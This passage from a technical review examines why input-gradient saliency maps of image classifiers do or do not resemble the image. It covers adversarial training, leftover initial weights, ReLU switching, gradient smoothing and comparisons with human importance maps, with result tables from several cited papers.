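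The ideal classifier also need not be robust. Tsipras and colleagues constructed data in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each very weakly related to it. Averaging the weak features gives an accuracy above 99%. But shifting each weak feature by a small amount, twice the distance between its class average and zero, makes their average indicate the wrong class. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on these data is right at most 19% of the time under such shifts. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the shifts.

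These results are compatible, because the weak features vary in every direction and the data have no off-manifold directions. A network can lose accuracy by ignoring changes along the manifold, but not by ignoring changes that leave it. The most image-like gradients should therefore come from networks that are robust only to changes that leave the manifold. Standard adversarial training makes networks robust to both kinds of change, which would explain why it improves gradients but lowers accuracy.

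### Training for alignment and gaining robustness

Causation might also run the other way, from aligned gradients to robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this on the networks whose logit-gradients they had trained towards target pictures, without using perturbed images or penalising the gradient's length. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for the most harmful small perturbation. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under attacks that limit either the total length of the perturbation (to 0.5) or the change in each pixel value (to 8/255).

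| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, length limit | Robust accuracy, pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, length limit | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

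The best targets gave nearly as much robustness as adversarial training against perturbations of limited length. On STL, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images, they gave more robustness than adversarial training (65.96% versus about 46%) and higher ordinary accuracy. Increasing the weight of the alignment term made the pictures clearer and the networks more robust.

Resemblance to the image can't be enough for robustness, because adding $\frac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every logit makes each logit-gradient look like the image but changes no prediction, on clean or perturbed inputs. The way training makes the gradients match their target must therefore matter too. A logit whose gradient always pointed at one reference image would depend only on the distance to that image and would vary smoothly. So even the crude one-image target may work by smoothing the logits, regardless of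 how the gradients look to a person.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used an even simpler target, the edges of the image. They measured edge strength at each pixel as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet so that the logit-gradients of likely classes pointed in the direction of this edge map. For comparison, they trained other copies adversarially or with a penalty on the sum of the loss-gradient's absolute values. The last two columns give the average correlation, across pixels, between the logarithms of the gradient's size and the edge strength. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

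| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edge correlation, logit-gradient | Edge correlation, loss-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Edge target | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The ordinary network's gradient tends to be larger in flat areas of the image than at edges, so it still contains the image's structure, but in reverse. This network is also the most accurate in the table, which is further evidence that robustness and accuracy affect gradients differently.

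Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the 35.02% as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is surprising because the target restricts only the gradient's direction. The edge map is also the same for every class, so a network could meet the target by adding one function to all its logits, which would give it no robustness. The lower correlation for the loss-gradient (0.39 against 0.61) suggests that the trained network did this to some extent. Applying the edge target to the loss-gradient, where a shared function cancels, did not give good results, and neither did applying it to the saliency map. The evidence for the causal claim therefore comes from only one version of the method, and it isn't clear why that version works and the others don't.

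### What robust networks recognise in noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at insensitivity from the other side, through all the inputs that a network confidently accepts as members of a class. They call the set of inputs to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the log-probability until the network passes this threshold. They estimate the set's dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

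$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 2.

On CIFAR-10, photographs of a single class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. The perceptual manifolds of an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072. A network can thus classify real photographs very well and still classify almost any kind of noise as a cat after a slight adjustment to the noise. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust.

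The samples were recognisable only when the dimension was low. Those from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from sets with 80 to 140 dimensions. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable for any class. Robust training therefore doesn't guarantee that gradients lead from noise to an object. Santurkar and colleagues started from blurry, class-specific random images, which probably helped.

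The dimension partly reflects the sampling method. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and an ordinary network passes the confidence threshold after such a small change that the samples are still almost pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from the starting noise was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. A high dimension may therefore show little more than that a small change is enough to push the network past the threshold.

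## What ordinary training leaves in the gradient: initial weights, activation functions and implicit smoothing

Robust training removes much of the off-manifold part of a network's input-gradient. Ordinary training has no loss term that does this, so the input-gradient of an ordinarily trained network contains a lot of noise along with a faint outline of the image. Some of the noise comes from the network's random initial weights, and some comes from ReLUs that switch on or off between neighbouring inputs.

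### Random weights that training never changes

Suppose again that images have two pixels and the second is always zero. A linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ starts with the weights $(0, 3)$. For each training image $x$, gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \ell'(f(x))\, x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $f$. This change is a multiple of the image, and every image has a zero in second place, so $w_2$ stays at 3 however long training lasts. If $w_1$ grows to 4, the trained model's input-gradient is $(4, 3)$, and 36% of its squared length is left over from the random start. Nobody had to tamper with the network to put that slope there.

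Real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so a leftover weight does fade, but sometimes very slowly. If the second pixel has variance $v$ and is unrelated to the first pixel and the label, each step of gradient descent on half the squared error multiplies $w_2$ by about $1 - \eta v$. With $v = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.1$, about 90% of the weight remains after 10,000 steps.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. The other 2,856 directions share the remaining 5%, so their average variance is about 250 times smaller. Melamed and colleagues then study the extreme case, in which the data have no variance at all in $\ell$ of the $d$ directions. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs:

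$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0, w_i^\top x)$$

Training changes only the first-layer weights $w_i$, while every $u_i$ stays at $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. Each update to $w_i$ is a combination of training images, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to all the data, $\hat w_i$, keeps its initial value. At an image in the data's subspace, the off-manifold part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active neurons.

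This sum is random noise, because the image and the training affect only which neurons contribute to it. Its typical length is $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$ when $k$ neurons are on and the initial weights have the standard variance of $1/d$. Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is almost certainly at least $1/\sqrt 2$ of that. If half the neurons are on and $\ell$ is 2,856, as in the CIFAR-10 example, the typical length is about 0.68 and the lower bound is 0.48.

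Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single noise pattern, added or subtracted depending on the predicted class, can change the network's decision for any image in the subspace. This proof requires far more perpendicular directions than neurons, so with the CIFAR-10 numbers the network could have only eight hidden neurons. They call this condition a technical limitation of the proof, and their bound on the gradient holds without it.

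Smaller initial weights leave less noise. With $d = 3{,}072$, making them 78 times smaller than usual lowers the upper bound on the off-manifold part to $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ also shrinks what remains of the initial weights, multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and 78,000 steps, which are ordinary settings for CIFAR-10, about 2% would remain. In practice the figure would be higher, because the step size usually shrinks during training. The remaining initial weights should therefore matter most in networks trained with little or no weight decay.

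Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits reduced to 32 dimensions, using smaller and smaller initial weights in the first layer. The networks became harder to fool with perturbations perpendicular to the data's subspace, while their resistance to perturbations within it hardly changed. One would expect this result if the initial weights caused the vulnerability to perpendicular perturbations.

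Photographs probably don't lie in a flat subspace, though. If the data manifold curves, a direction perpendicular to it at one image can run along it at another. Gradient descent changes the weights in such a direction, so part of what looks like noise in the gradient at one image may be structure learned from other images.

### Measuring how much of the gradient follows the data

To measure the on-manifold part of the gradient, Bordt and colleagues made a dataset whose manifold is known. They trained a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that can also generate new images from random codes, on handwritten digits. They then decoded random ten-number codes into a new set of digits, MNIST32, and labelled them with a separate classifier. Every image lies exactly on a ten-dimensional surface, and the derivatives of the decoder's output with respect to the ten code numbers span the tangent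 space.

Realistic photographs need much longer codes, and if the code is as long as the image, even a random vector lies entirely in the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues therefore passed real images from CIFAR-10 and from sets of handwritten letters, chest X-rays and retinal photographs through an autoencoder, and trained their classifiers on the reconstructions. Their results for these datasets therefore apply to somewhat blurred versions of the images.

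The table gives the average fraction of a map's length that lay in the tangent space on MNIST32. Squaring this fraction gives the approximate share of the squared length.

| Map on MNIST32 | Fraction of length | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, ordinary training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, ordinary training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

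The ordinary network had a test accuracy above 99%, yet about nine-tenths of its gradient's squared length was off the manifold. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier was 94.1% accurate, the gradient was even closer to random. The gradients that Bordt and colleagues showed in their user study had an average fraction of 0.27, compared with about 0.22 for a random vector. For the X-rays, they put the random baseline at 0.20, but their formula gives $\sqrt{7168/57344}$, or 0.35, so it is doubtful that the gradient has a higher fraction than a random vector on that dataset, as claimed for every dataset.

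Adversarial training raised the fraction on every dataset tested. Methods that further process an ordinary gradient gave smaller and less consistent gains. Among these, gradient times input had the highest fraction on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad had the highest on the letters and both medical datasets. Bordt and colleagues write in one place that SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all improved on the plain gradient on every dataset, but in another that SmoothGrad didn't on MNIST32. When they enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, SmoothGrad did help, although every method's fraction fell.

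When asked which map better highlighted the object in a CIFAR-10 picture, participants chose gradient times input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. Bordt and colleagues attribute this preference to the fact that a larger fraction of gradient times input lies in the tangent space (0.43 on average). But multiplying the gradient by the image puts the object into the map anyway, so the preference is weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

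They also tracked how much of the gradient lay in the tangent space during training on MNIST32. At the start, this fraction was no better than random. It rose quickly in the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. A network trained on random labels still learned some properties of the data manifold, so those properties can't have come from the labels.

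The update rule suggests why. Every change to a first-layer weight vector is a combination of training images in a fully connected network, and of image patches in a convolutional one. The labels affect only how much each image contributes. Structure from the images can therefore enter the weights, and through them the gradient, even when the network can learn nothing that generalises. However, the random-label result is for artificial digits, and a gradient can lie in the tangent space without looking like the particular image.

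### A perfectly accurate classifier whose gradient leaves the manifold

Bordt and colleagues also prove that perfect generalisation doesn't guarantee an on-manifold gradient. For any number of dimensions above one, there is a data manifold and a max-margin classifier whose gradient lies in the manifold's tangent space for at least 49% of the data and is perpendicular to it for at least another 49%, even though the classifier makes no test errors.

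Suppose, for example, that two-pixel images lie on the sides of a square with corners at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and the label is the sign of the first pixel, $x_1$. A narrow gap in the data around $x_1 = 0$ separates the classes. The classifier with the largest margin uses only the first pixel, so its gradient points along $(1, 0)$ everywhere. This direction is parallel to the data on the top and bottom sides and perpendicular to the data on the left and right sides.

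The proof uses a longer curve that follows the edges of a cube in $d$ dimensions, so that the data don't fit into any smaller flat subspace. Half of the curve runs in the direction of the first coordinate and half runs perpendicular to it. With a gap of width $2\epsilon$ between the classes and $\phi(z) = \max(0, z)$, the classifier is, up to a constant factor,

$$f(x) = \phi(x_1 + \epsilon) - \phi(\epsilon - x_1)$$

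For $x_1 > \epsilon$ only the first term is active, and for $x_1 < -\epsilon$ only the second is. The slope in $x_1$ is 1 in both cases, and all other slopes are zero. Bordt and colleagues show that this classifier has the largest margin by checking the optimality conditions of Chizat and Bach, which here involve only the two points closest to the gap. They then smooth the curve's corners.

This classifier has no leftover initial weights. Its gradient points off the manifold on half the data because the classifier uses the first coordinate everywhere, even where that coordinate doesn't vary. Feature leakage works in much the same way, since features useful for some images show up in the gradients of others.

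Like the feature-leakage theorem, this theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, for data designed for the purpose. It is also consistent with the result about ideal classifiers. On the left and right sides of the square, an ideal classifier would be practically certain of the label, so its log-probability gradient would be almost zero there.

### ReLUs that switch between neighbouring inputs

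The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. A ReLU network's gradient at a pixel is therefore a sum over the paths from that pixel to the output whose neurons are all on, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A tiny change to the image can switch a neuron on or off, which adds or removes every path through it at once.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues calculated how quickly this makes the gradients at different inputs unrelated in a network with random weights. If each neuron is on for half of all inputs, only half the neurons that are on for one input are also on for a second, unrelated input. Each layer therefore halves the correlation between the two gradients. After 24 layers the correlation is about 0.00000006, so the gradients look like independent noise. Skip connections, which add a layer's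 input to its output, keep some paths open whichever neurons are on. In the simplest residual network, each layer multiplies the correlation by 3/4, which leaves about 0.001 after 24 layers.

These calculations apply to untrained networks. They also describe how the gradient changes between images, whereas grain is variation between neighbouring pixels in a single map.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why small, rapid changes in a network's output affect its gradient so strongly. The derivative of $a\sin(\omega x)$ has amplitude $a\omega$, so differentiation amplifies a component in proportion to its frequency. For example, in $f = \sin(x_1) + 0.1\sin(50x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are pixels, the second term adds or subtracts at most 0.1, but its derivative can reach 5, while the derivative of the first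 term never exceeds 1.

SmoothGrad counteracts this. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies each component by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the largest derivative for the second pixel drops from 5 to about 0.00002, while that for the first stays at 0.995, which reverses their order of importance. A SmoothGrad map therefore shows mainly frequencies near $1/\sigma$, and two users who choose different noise levels can get contradictory maps of the same network.

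Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour derive a similar damping for averages of squared gradients, but the damping can't hold in general, because squares are never negative and so don't cancel. The mean square of the second pixel's derivative is about 12.5 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and stays there as the noise increases.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether ReLUs cause the grain within a map. They trained convolutional networks with the smooth function $\frac1\beta\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$ in place of each ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues used the same function, but only to draw maps of already trained networks. With $\beta = 0.9$, the function's derivative rises from 0.29 at $z = -1$ to 0.71 at $z = 1$, whereas a ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$.

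To measure grain, they split each map into waves across its width and height and averaged the waves' frequencies, weighted by strength. The table gives the results in the paper's units for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Map | ReLU network | Smoothed network ($\beta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.205 |

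Smoothing the activation function roughly halved the average frequency of the plain gradient. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency less, and had hardly any effect on a network that was already smooth. The frequency also rose with $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, over ten training runs each.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues stopped training each Imagenette network when it reached 60% validation accuracy. The networks compared here are therefore almost equally accurate, so the large difference in grain can't come from a difference in generalisation. But 60% is low for ten classes. When they trained for about 200 epochs without this limit, the pattern became less clear and the smoothest networks were less accurate.

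The activation function is only one of several influences. Batch normalisation strongly increased the high frequencies, while depth and skip connections made little difference. In a vision transformer, replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, slightly raised the average frequency from 0.239 to 0.248, although the theory predicts that it should fall.

A map can have a low average frequency without resembling the image. A blur would have a very low average frequency, and a precise drawing of an object's edges would need high frequencies. The experiment shows that ReLUs cause much of the grain in convolutional networks, but it doesn't show where the outline comes from.

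### Clearer maps from unchanged networks

If switching hides structure that the network has already learned, some of it should be recoverable without retraining. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) does this by changing only the backward pass, so the predictions stay the same. It replaces the ReLU's derivative with a soft value such as $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau = 0.6$. A neuron with input −0.1 then passes on 43% of the gradient instead of none, and one with input 0.1 passes on 57% instead of all of it. This approximates the neuron's average derivative over nearby images, some of which would switch it. The method softens max-pooling in a similar way.

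One experiment compared plain and softened gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. With softening, a pretrained ResNet50's score for how much of the gradient map falls on the right class in a mosaic of pictures rose from 0.634 to 0.746. Its score for how much the map changes under small perturbations fell from 0.952 to 0.119. Across all networks, procedures and measures, the softened version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven.

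Following the softened gradient of the "ostrich" logit for ten steps produced necks, eyes and beaks in photographs that contained no ostrich, whereas following the plain gradient usually produced noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues conclude that meaningful alignment is already present in standard pretrained networks.

Changing the backward pass can produce misleading gradients, as when guided backpropagation redraws an image from random weights. The paper's main comparisons don't include a weight-randomisation test to check for this. But softening keeps gradients of both signs, so the copies of the image in a random network should still largely cancel, and random weights contain no information about ostriches. The recovered features were therefore most likely learned but obscured by hard switching in the plain gradient.

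Satkiewicz and colleagues also found that softening made the maps less specific to the target class. After several steps, the ResNet50 maps for that class and for a random other class were more similar with softened gradients (0.212) than with plain ones (0.002). They suggest this is because the classes share visual features. A softened map is also not the network's derivative, so it doesn't give the network's exact response to a tiny pixel change.

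In a transformer, the grain may also come from how the factors inside its layers change with the input. Many layers multiply their input by factors that depend on it, as in $a(x)\,x$. The derivative is $a(x) + a'(x)\,x$, and the second term describes how the factor changes. *DAVE* (2026) drops this term by treating the factors as constants, then averages the result over noisy and transformed copies of the image. Its maps look sharper and follow objects more closely than those of transformers designed to be interpretable. The averaging may account for part of this, so some of the detail might be missing from a map computed on the original image alone.

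*Hidden Monotonicity* takes a third route and splits a pretrained ReLU network into two parts, $f = g - h$, whose outputs never decrease when their inputs increase. The split rests on the identity

$$\max(0, a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the ReLU gives 0, but the two parts are both 5, so they keep information that the ReLU discards. On a VGG16, maps drawn from one part at an intermediate layer peaked on the object in up to 94% of images, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients.

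This split doesn't change the predictions, but it isn't unique. Adding the same suitable function to $g$ and $h$ leaves $f$ unchanged but changes the gradient of $g$, just as adding one function to every logit changes the gradient of each logit. So a clear map of $g$ alone may partly reflect the chosen split.

Together, these methods make it likely that ordinary networks contain more image structure than their plain gradients show, but they don't establish that the networks acquired it by learning to generalise. To establish that, one would have to apply the same methods to networks trained on photographs with random labels.

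### Smoothing by the optimiser

Ordinary training may also smooth a network without any penalty in the loss. Barrett and Dherin (2020) showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ doesn't quite follow the downhill path of the loss $L$. It stays closer to the downhill path of

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|^2$$

For the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 0.1, one step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9. Following the original loss continuously for the same time would multiply it by 0.9048, and following the modified loss would multiply it by 0.9003. Finite steps therefore act like a small penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights $\theta$, not the pixels.

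The first layer connects the two. Let $W$ be its weight matrix and $\delta$ the derivative of the logit with respect to the layer's output $Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, whose length is $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and the input-gradient is $W^\top\delta$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\, \|\nabla_W f\|$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Ma and Ying (2021) use this link in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Their argument rests on stability, because an optimiser can't settle in a minimum that is too sharply curved for its step size.

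For one training image that the network fits exactly, with half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is stable only if this is at most $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\|\nabla_\theta f\|$ can be at most about 4.5, which also limits the input-gradient. Cross-entropy weakens the limit. With two classes, the curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so at $p = 0.99$ the logit's weight gradient could be about ten times as long.

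*Why Neural Networks Find Simple Solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) measured input-gradients using "geometric complexity", the average squared length of all the logit-gradients over the training images. This measure fell with larger step sizes and smaller batches, as expected if the optimiser smooths the network. It has the same form as an explicit penalty on input-gradients, which tends to remove their off-manifold part.

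The two-pixel model shows why implicit smoothing may not shrink leftover weights. The second pixel is always zero in the training images, so neither the training loss nor $\|\nabla_w L\|^2$ depends on $w_2$. A larger step size therefore doesn't shrink $w_2$, which stays at 3. In the inequality, that weight is part of $\|W\|$, which the optimiser's smoothing doesn't control. The same holds for the perpendicular weights in the networks of Melamed and colleagues. Weight decay or an explicit penalty on the input-gradient would shrink these weights.

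None of these three papers measures whether the gradients become more image-like, and a gradient can get shorter without looking any different. Ordinary networks already get whatever smoothing their optimiser provides, and their gradients are still grainy. The effect might contribute to the faint outline, but nobody has shown that it is large enough to be visible. One could test this by training the same architecture to the same accuracy with different step sizes and comparing how closely the gradients match the images.

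## Whether alignment rises with accuracy across networks

If learning what generalises is one cause of image-like gradients, networks that generalise better should tend to have more image-like gradients, even if other causes produce exceptions. One can check this without altering any network, by comparing accuracy and gradients at different stages of a training run or across networks that different groups trained in the ordinary way.

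### One network during training

In the first version of their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret used the logit-gradients of a standard ResNet to generate images of each CIFAR-100 class after different numbers of training epochs (passes through the training images). The table shows how often a separately trained VGG-11 assigned these images to the intended class.

| Epoch | Images generated from random noise | Images generated from slightly noisy photographs |
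|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| 50 | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Srinivas and Fleuret give no test accuracy for these epochs, but it normally rises during such a run. The network therefore most likely got better at classifying while the generated images got worse.

Images from an untrained network should score about 1%, the rate for random guessing, so the quality must have risen before epoch 25 and then fallen. Bordt and colleagues tracked the on-manifold part of the gradient on artificial digits, and it also rose early and fell later. The early rise fits the idea that learning to classify helps make gradients image-like. But a network can also learn structure from images with random labels, so the rise alone doesn't show that generalisation is responsible.

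Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that early stopping (ending training before the network has fitted its training images as closely as it can) might account for the structure in ordinary gradients. The network's implicit density model got worse as training went on, so stopping early would preserve a better one. But this explanation can't account for the faint outlines in networks trained to the end, because by epoch 150 the generated images were barely better than chance.

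The generated images are also only indirect evidence about alignment, because a network that generates poor images can still have gradients that show the object when they are computed at real photographs. The procedure matters too. A finished baseline scored 59% in the published version of the paper, so another procedure might have shown a smaller decline, or none.

### Agreement with human importance maps

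*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient maps across 84 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Most were convolutional networks, some were vision transformers, and 13 were trained to be robust to noise, adversarial perturbations or similar changes.

The human maps came from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem important for recognising the object, and a VGG16 network classifies the picture from those parts alone. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player marks it. Fel and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each network's gradient map and the human map of the same picture. They then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% would mean that a network's maps match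 the human maps as closely as the two halves' maps match each other.

The network with the highest agreement, a DenseNet121, reached only 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, reached 22%, as did a BagNet33 with only 63% accuracy. Among networks more accurate than the DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose.

As a control, Fel and colleagues compared each human map with the average of all the human maps, which is brightest in the middle because photographers usually put the object there. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this average did. Shrinking the maps by a factor of 4 or 16 removed much of their fine detail, but the more accurate networks still agreed less with people. The same pattern appeared with 200 pictures from Clicktionary, a version of the game with two human players.

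Agreement with people is different from resemblance to the image. Players mostly marked the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a spade, so a gradient that reproduced the whole photograph in perfect detail would score poorly. None of the 13 robust networks scored higher than the DenseNet121, although robust networks usually have much more image-like gradients than ordinary ones. The results therefore count most directly against the assumption that accurate networks highlight what people consider important, and only indirectly against a link between accuracy and resemblance.

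Fel and colleagues suggest that recent networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, or may exploit shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in this dataset but are not part of the object. Shortcuts would improve generalisation in the narrow sense of accuracy on test images from the same source, but they would also shift the gradient away from the object and make the maps less like the human ones.

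They also trained four networks to match the human maps. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a term to the training loss that compares the gradient map with the human map at several resolutions, concentrating on each map's most important areas. The results show that accuracy and agreement with people can rise together. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy by about four percentage points. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy.

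The gain in accuracy doesn't show that better-looking gradients help a network generalise, because the human maps mark the informative parts of the image, which the labels don't. Among targets without this information, Ganz and colleagues' diffusion-score target lowered a ResNet's accuracy but raised a transformer's, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' edge target lowered accuracy. The training recipe could also have caused the gain. Fel and colleagues verified that without the human maps, the recipe gave VGG16 and ResNet50 only their published accuracy, but they report no such check for the transformer.

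The harmonizer changed the network's behaviour as well as its maps. In another experiment, 199 people and the networks had to tell animals from other objects when only part of each object was visible. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the visible part much as people's did, although its training did not require this. But a map of the transformer's attention, which traces how it combines information from different places, agreed with people about equally well before and after harmonization (0.39 and 0.38). So whether the training appears to have changed which parts of the image the network uses depends on the type of map.

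### Changing the training objective alone

Published networks differ in much more than accuracy. Chang Ortega and colleagues avoided most of this problem because their 11 networks differed only in the balance between classification and density training. They rescaled the two objectives to have similar-sized effects on the weights, so $\alpha = 0.3$ means about 30% density training and 70% classification.

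Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest at about $\alpha = 0.3$, where the network's maps concentrated on the parts that people had marked. The maps were diffuse and fragmented with classification alone ($\alpha = 0$), and they became less focused again at higher settings. Density training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, as Grathwohl and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so the network whose maps best matched people's was probably not the most accurate one.

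The network trained purely on density had lower agreement, which gives the modest reading some support because it suggests that learning to tell classes apart helps a network produce maps that mark what matters. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that people click on whatever separates one category from another, but they call it post hoc. The best setting differed between tasks, and was 0.8 for matching how people divide their answers on ambiguous pictures.

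How they drew the maps makes them hard to compare with ordinary input-gradients. The classifier works on a compressed code $z$, and Chang Ortega and colleagues converted the gradient with respect to this code into pixels by multiplying it by the Jacobian $J$ of the autoencoder's decoder, the matrix of derivatives of each decoded pixel with respect to each code number:

$$\text{map} = J\, \nabla_z \log p(z)$$

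Every vector of the form $Jv$ lies in the tangent space of the decoded images, so all 11 maps get some image structure from the decoder. This can't explain the differences between the maps, because the decoder was always the same. Chang Ortega and colleagues also checked the autoencoder without further training, and it agreed with people less than the mixed networks did. The result comes from two training runs per setting.

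### The length of the gradient

A much stronger link with generalisation appears if one ignores what the gradient looks like and measures only its length. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. They mostly considered networks that classified every training image correctly, so a difference in test accuracy could not come from one network fitting the training data better. For each network they averaged

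$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial p_i(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}$$

over the test images. This is the combined length of the gradients of all the class probabilities.

Networks with shorter input-gradients generalised better. Gradients were longer and generalisation was poor when networks were trained on random labels or on the full dataset at every step. Gradients were shorter and generalisation was better with data augmentation (here, training on shifted copies of the images). The gradient's length at a single test image also helped predict how well the network would do on that image.

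This is partly because the gradients of probabilities nearly vanish when a network is confident, so the measure is small for a network that is confident on unseen images. Logit-gradients don't shrink in this way, and Novak and colleagues found that the length of these gradients predicted test performance less well.

*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the finding to convolutional networks, measuring how much a network's output changes under random changes to its input. This sensitivity predicted the test loss even when measured before training. An untrained network has learned nothing, so this early link must come from the architecture and the initial weights, which affect both sensitivity and later performance.

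Drawing a saliency map also removes the gradient's length, because the values are rescaled to fill the range from black to white. Gradients of $(4, 3)$ and $(0.4, 0.3)$ produce the same picture, although the second is ten times shorter. One network could therefore generalise better than another and have much shorter gradients, yet produce identical maps. Shortening the gradients on purpose does not necessarily improve generalisation either. Srinivas and Fleuret's gradient-norm regularised ResNet was slightly less accurate than their baseline.

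### The average over a dataset

The direction of the gradients is also informative if one averages over many images. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, studied the average gradient outer product,

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_k)\, \nabla f(x_k)^\top$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the training images. Each diagonal entry of this matrix is the average squared derivative for one pixel, so the diagonal can be drawn as a picture of the pixels that matter across the dataset.

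They propose that a fully connected network learns features by making $W^\top W$ proportional to $M$, where $W$ is the weight matrix of its first layer, and likewise in later layers. The two matrices are related in any case. If $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output $Wx$, the chain rule gives $\nabla f = W^\top \delta$ and

$$M = W^\top \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \delta_k \delta_k^\top\Big) W$$

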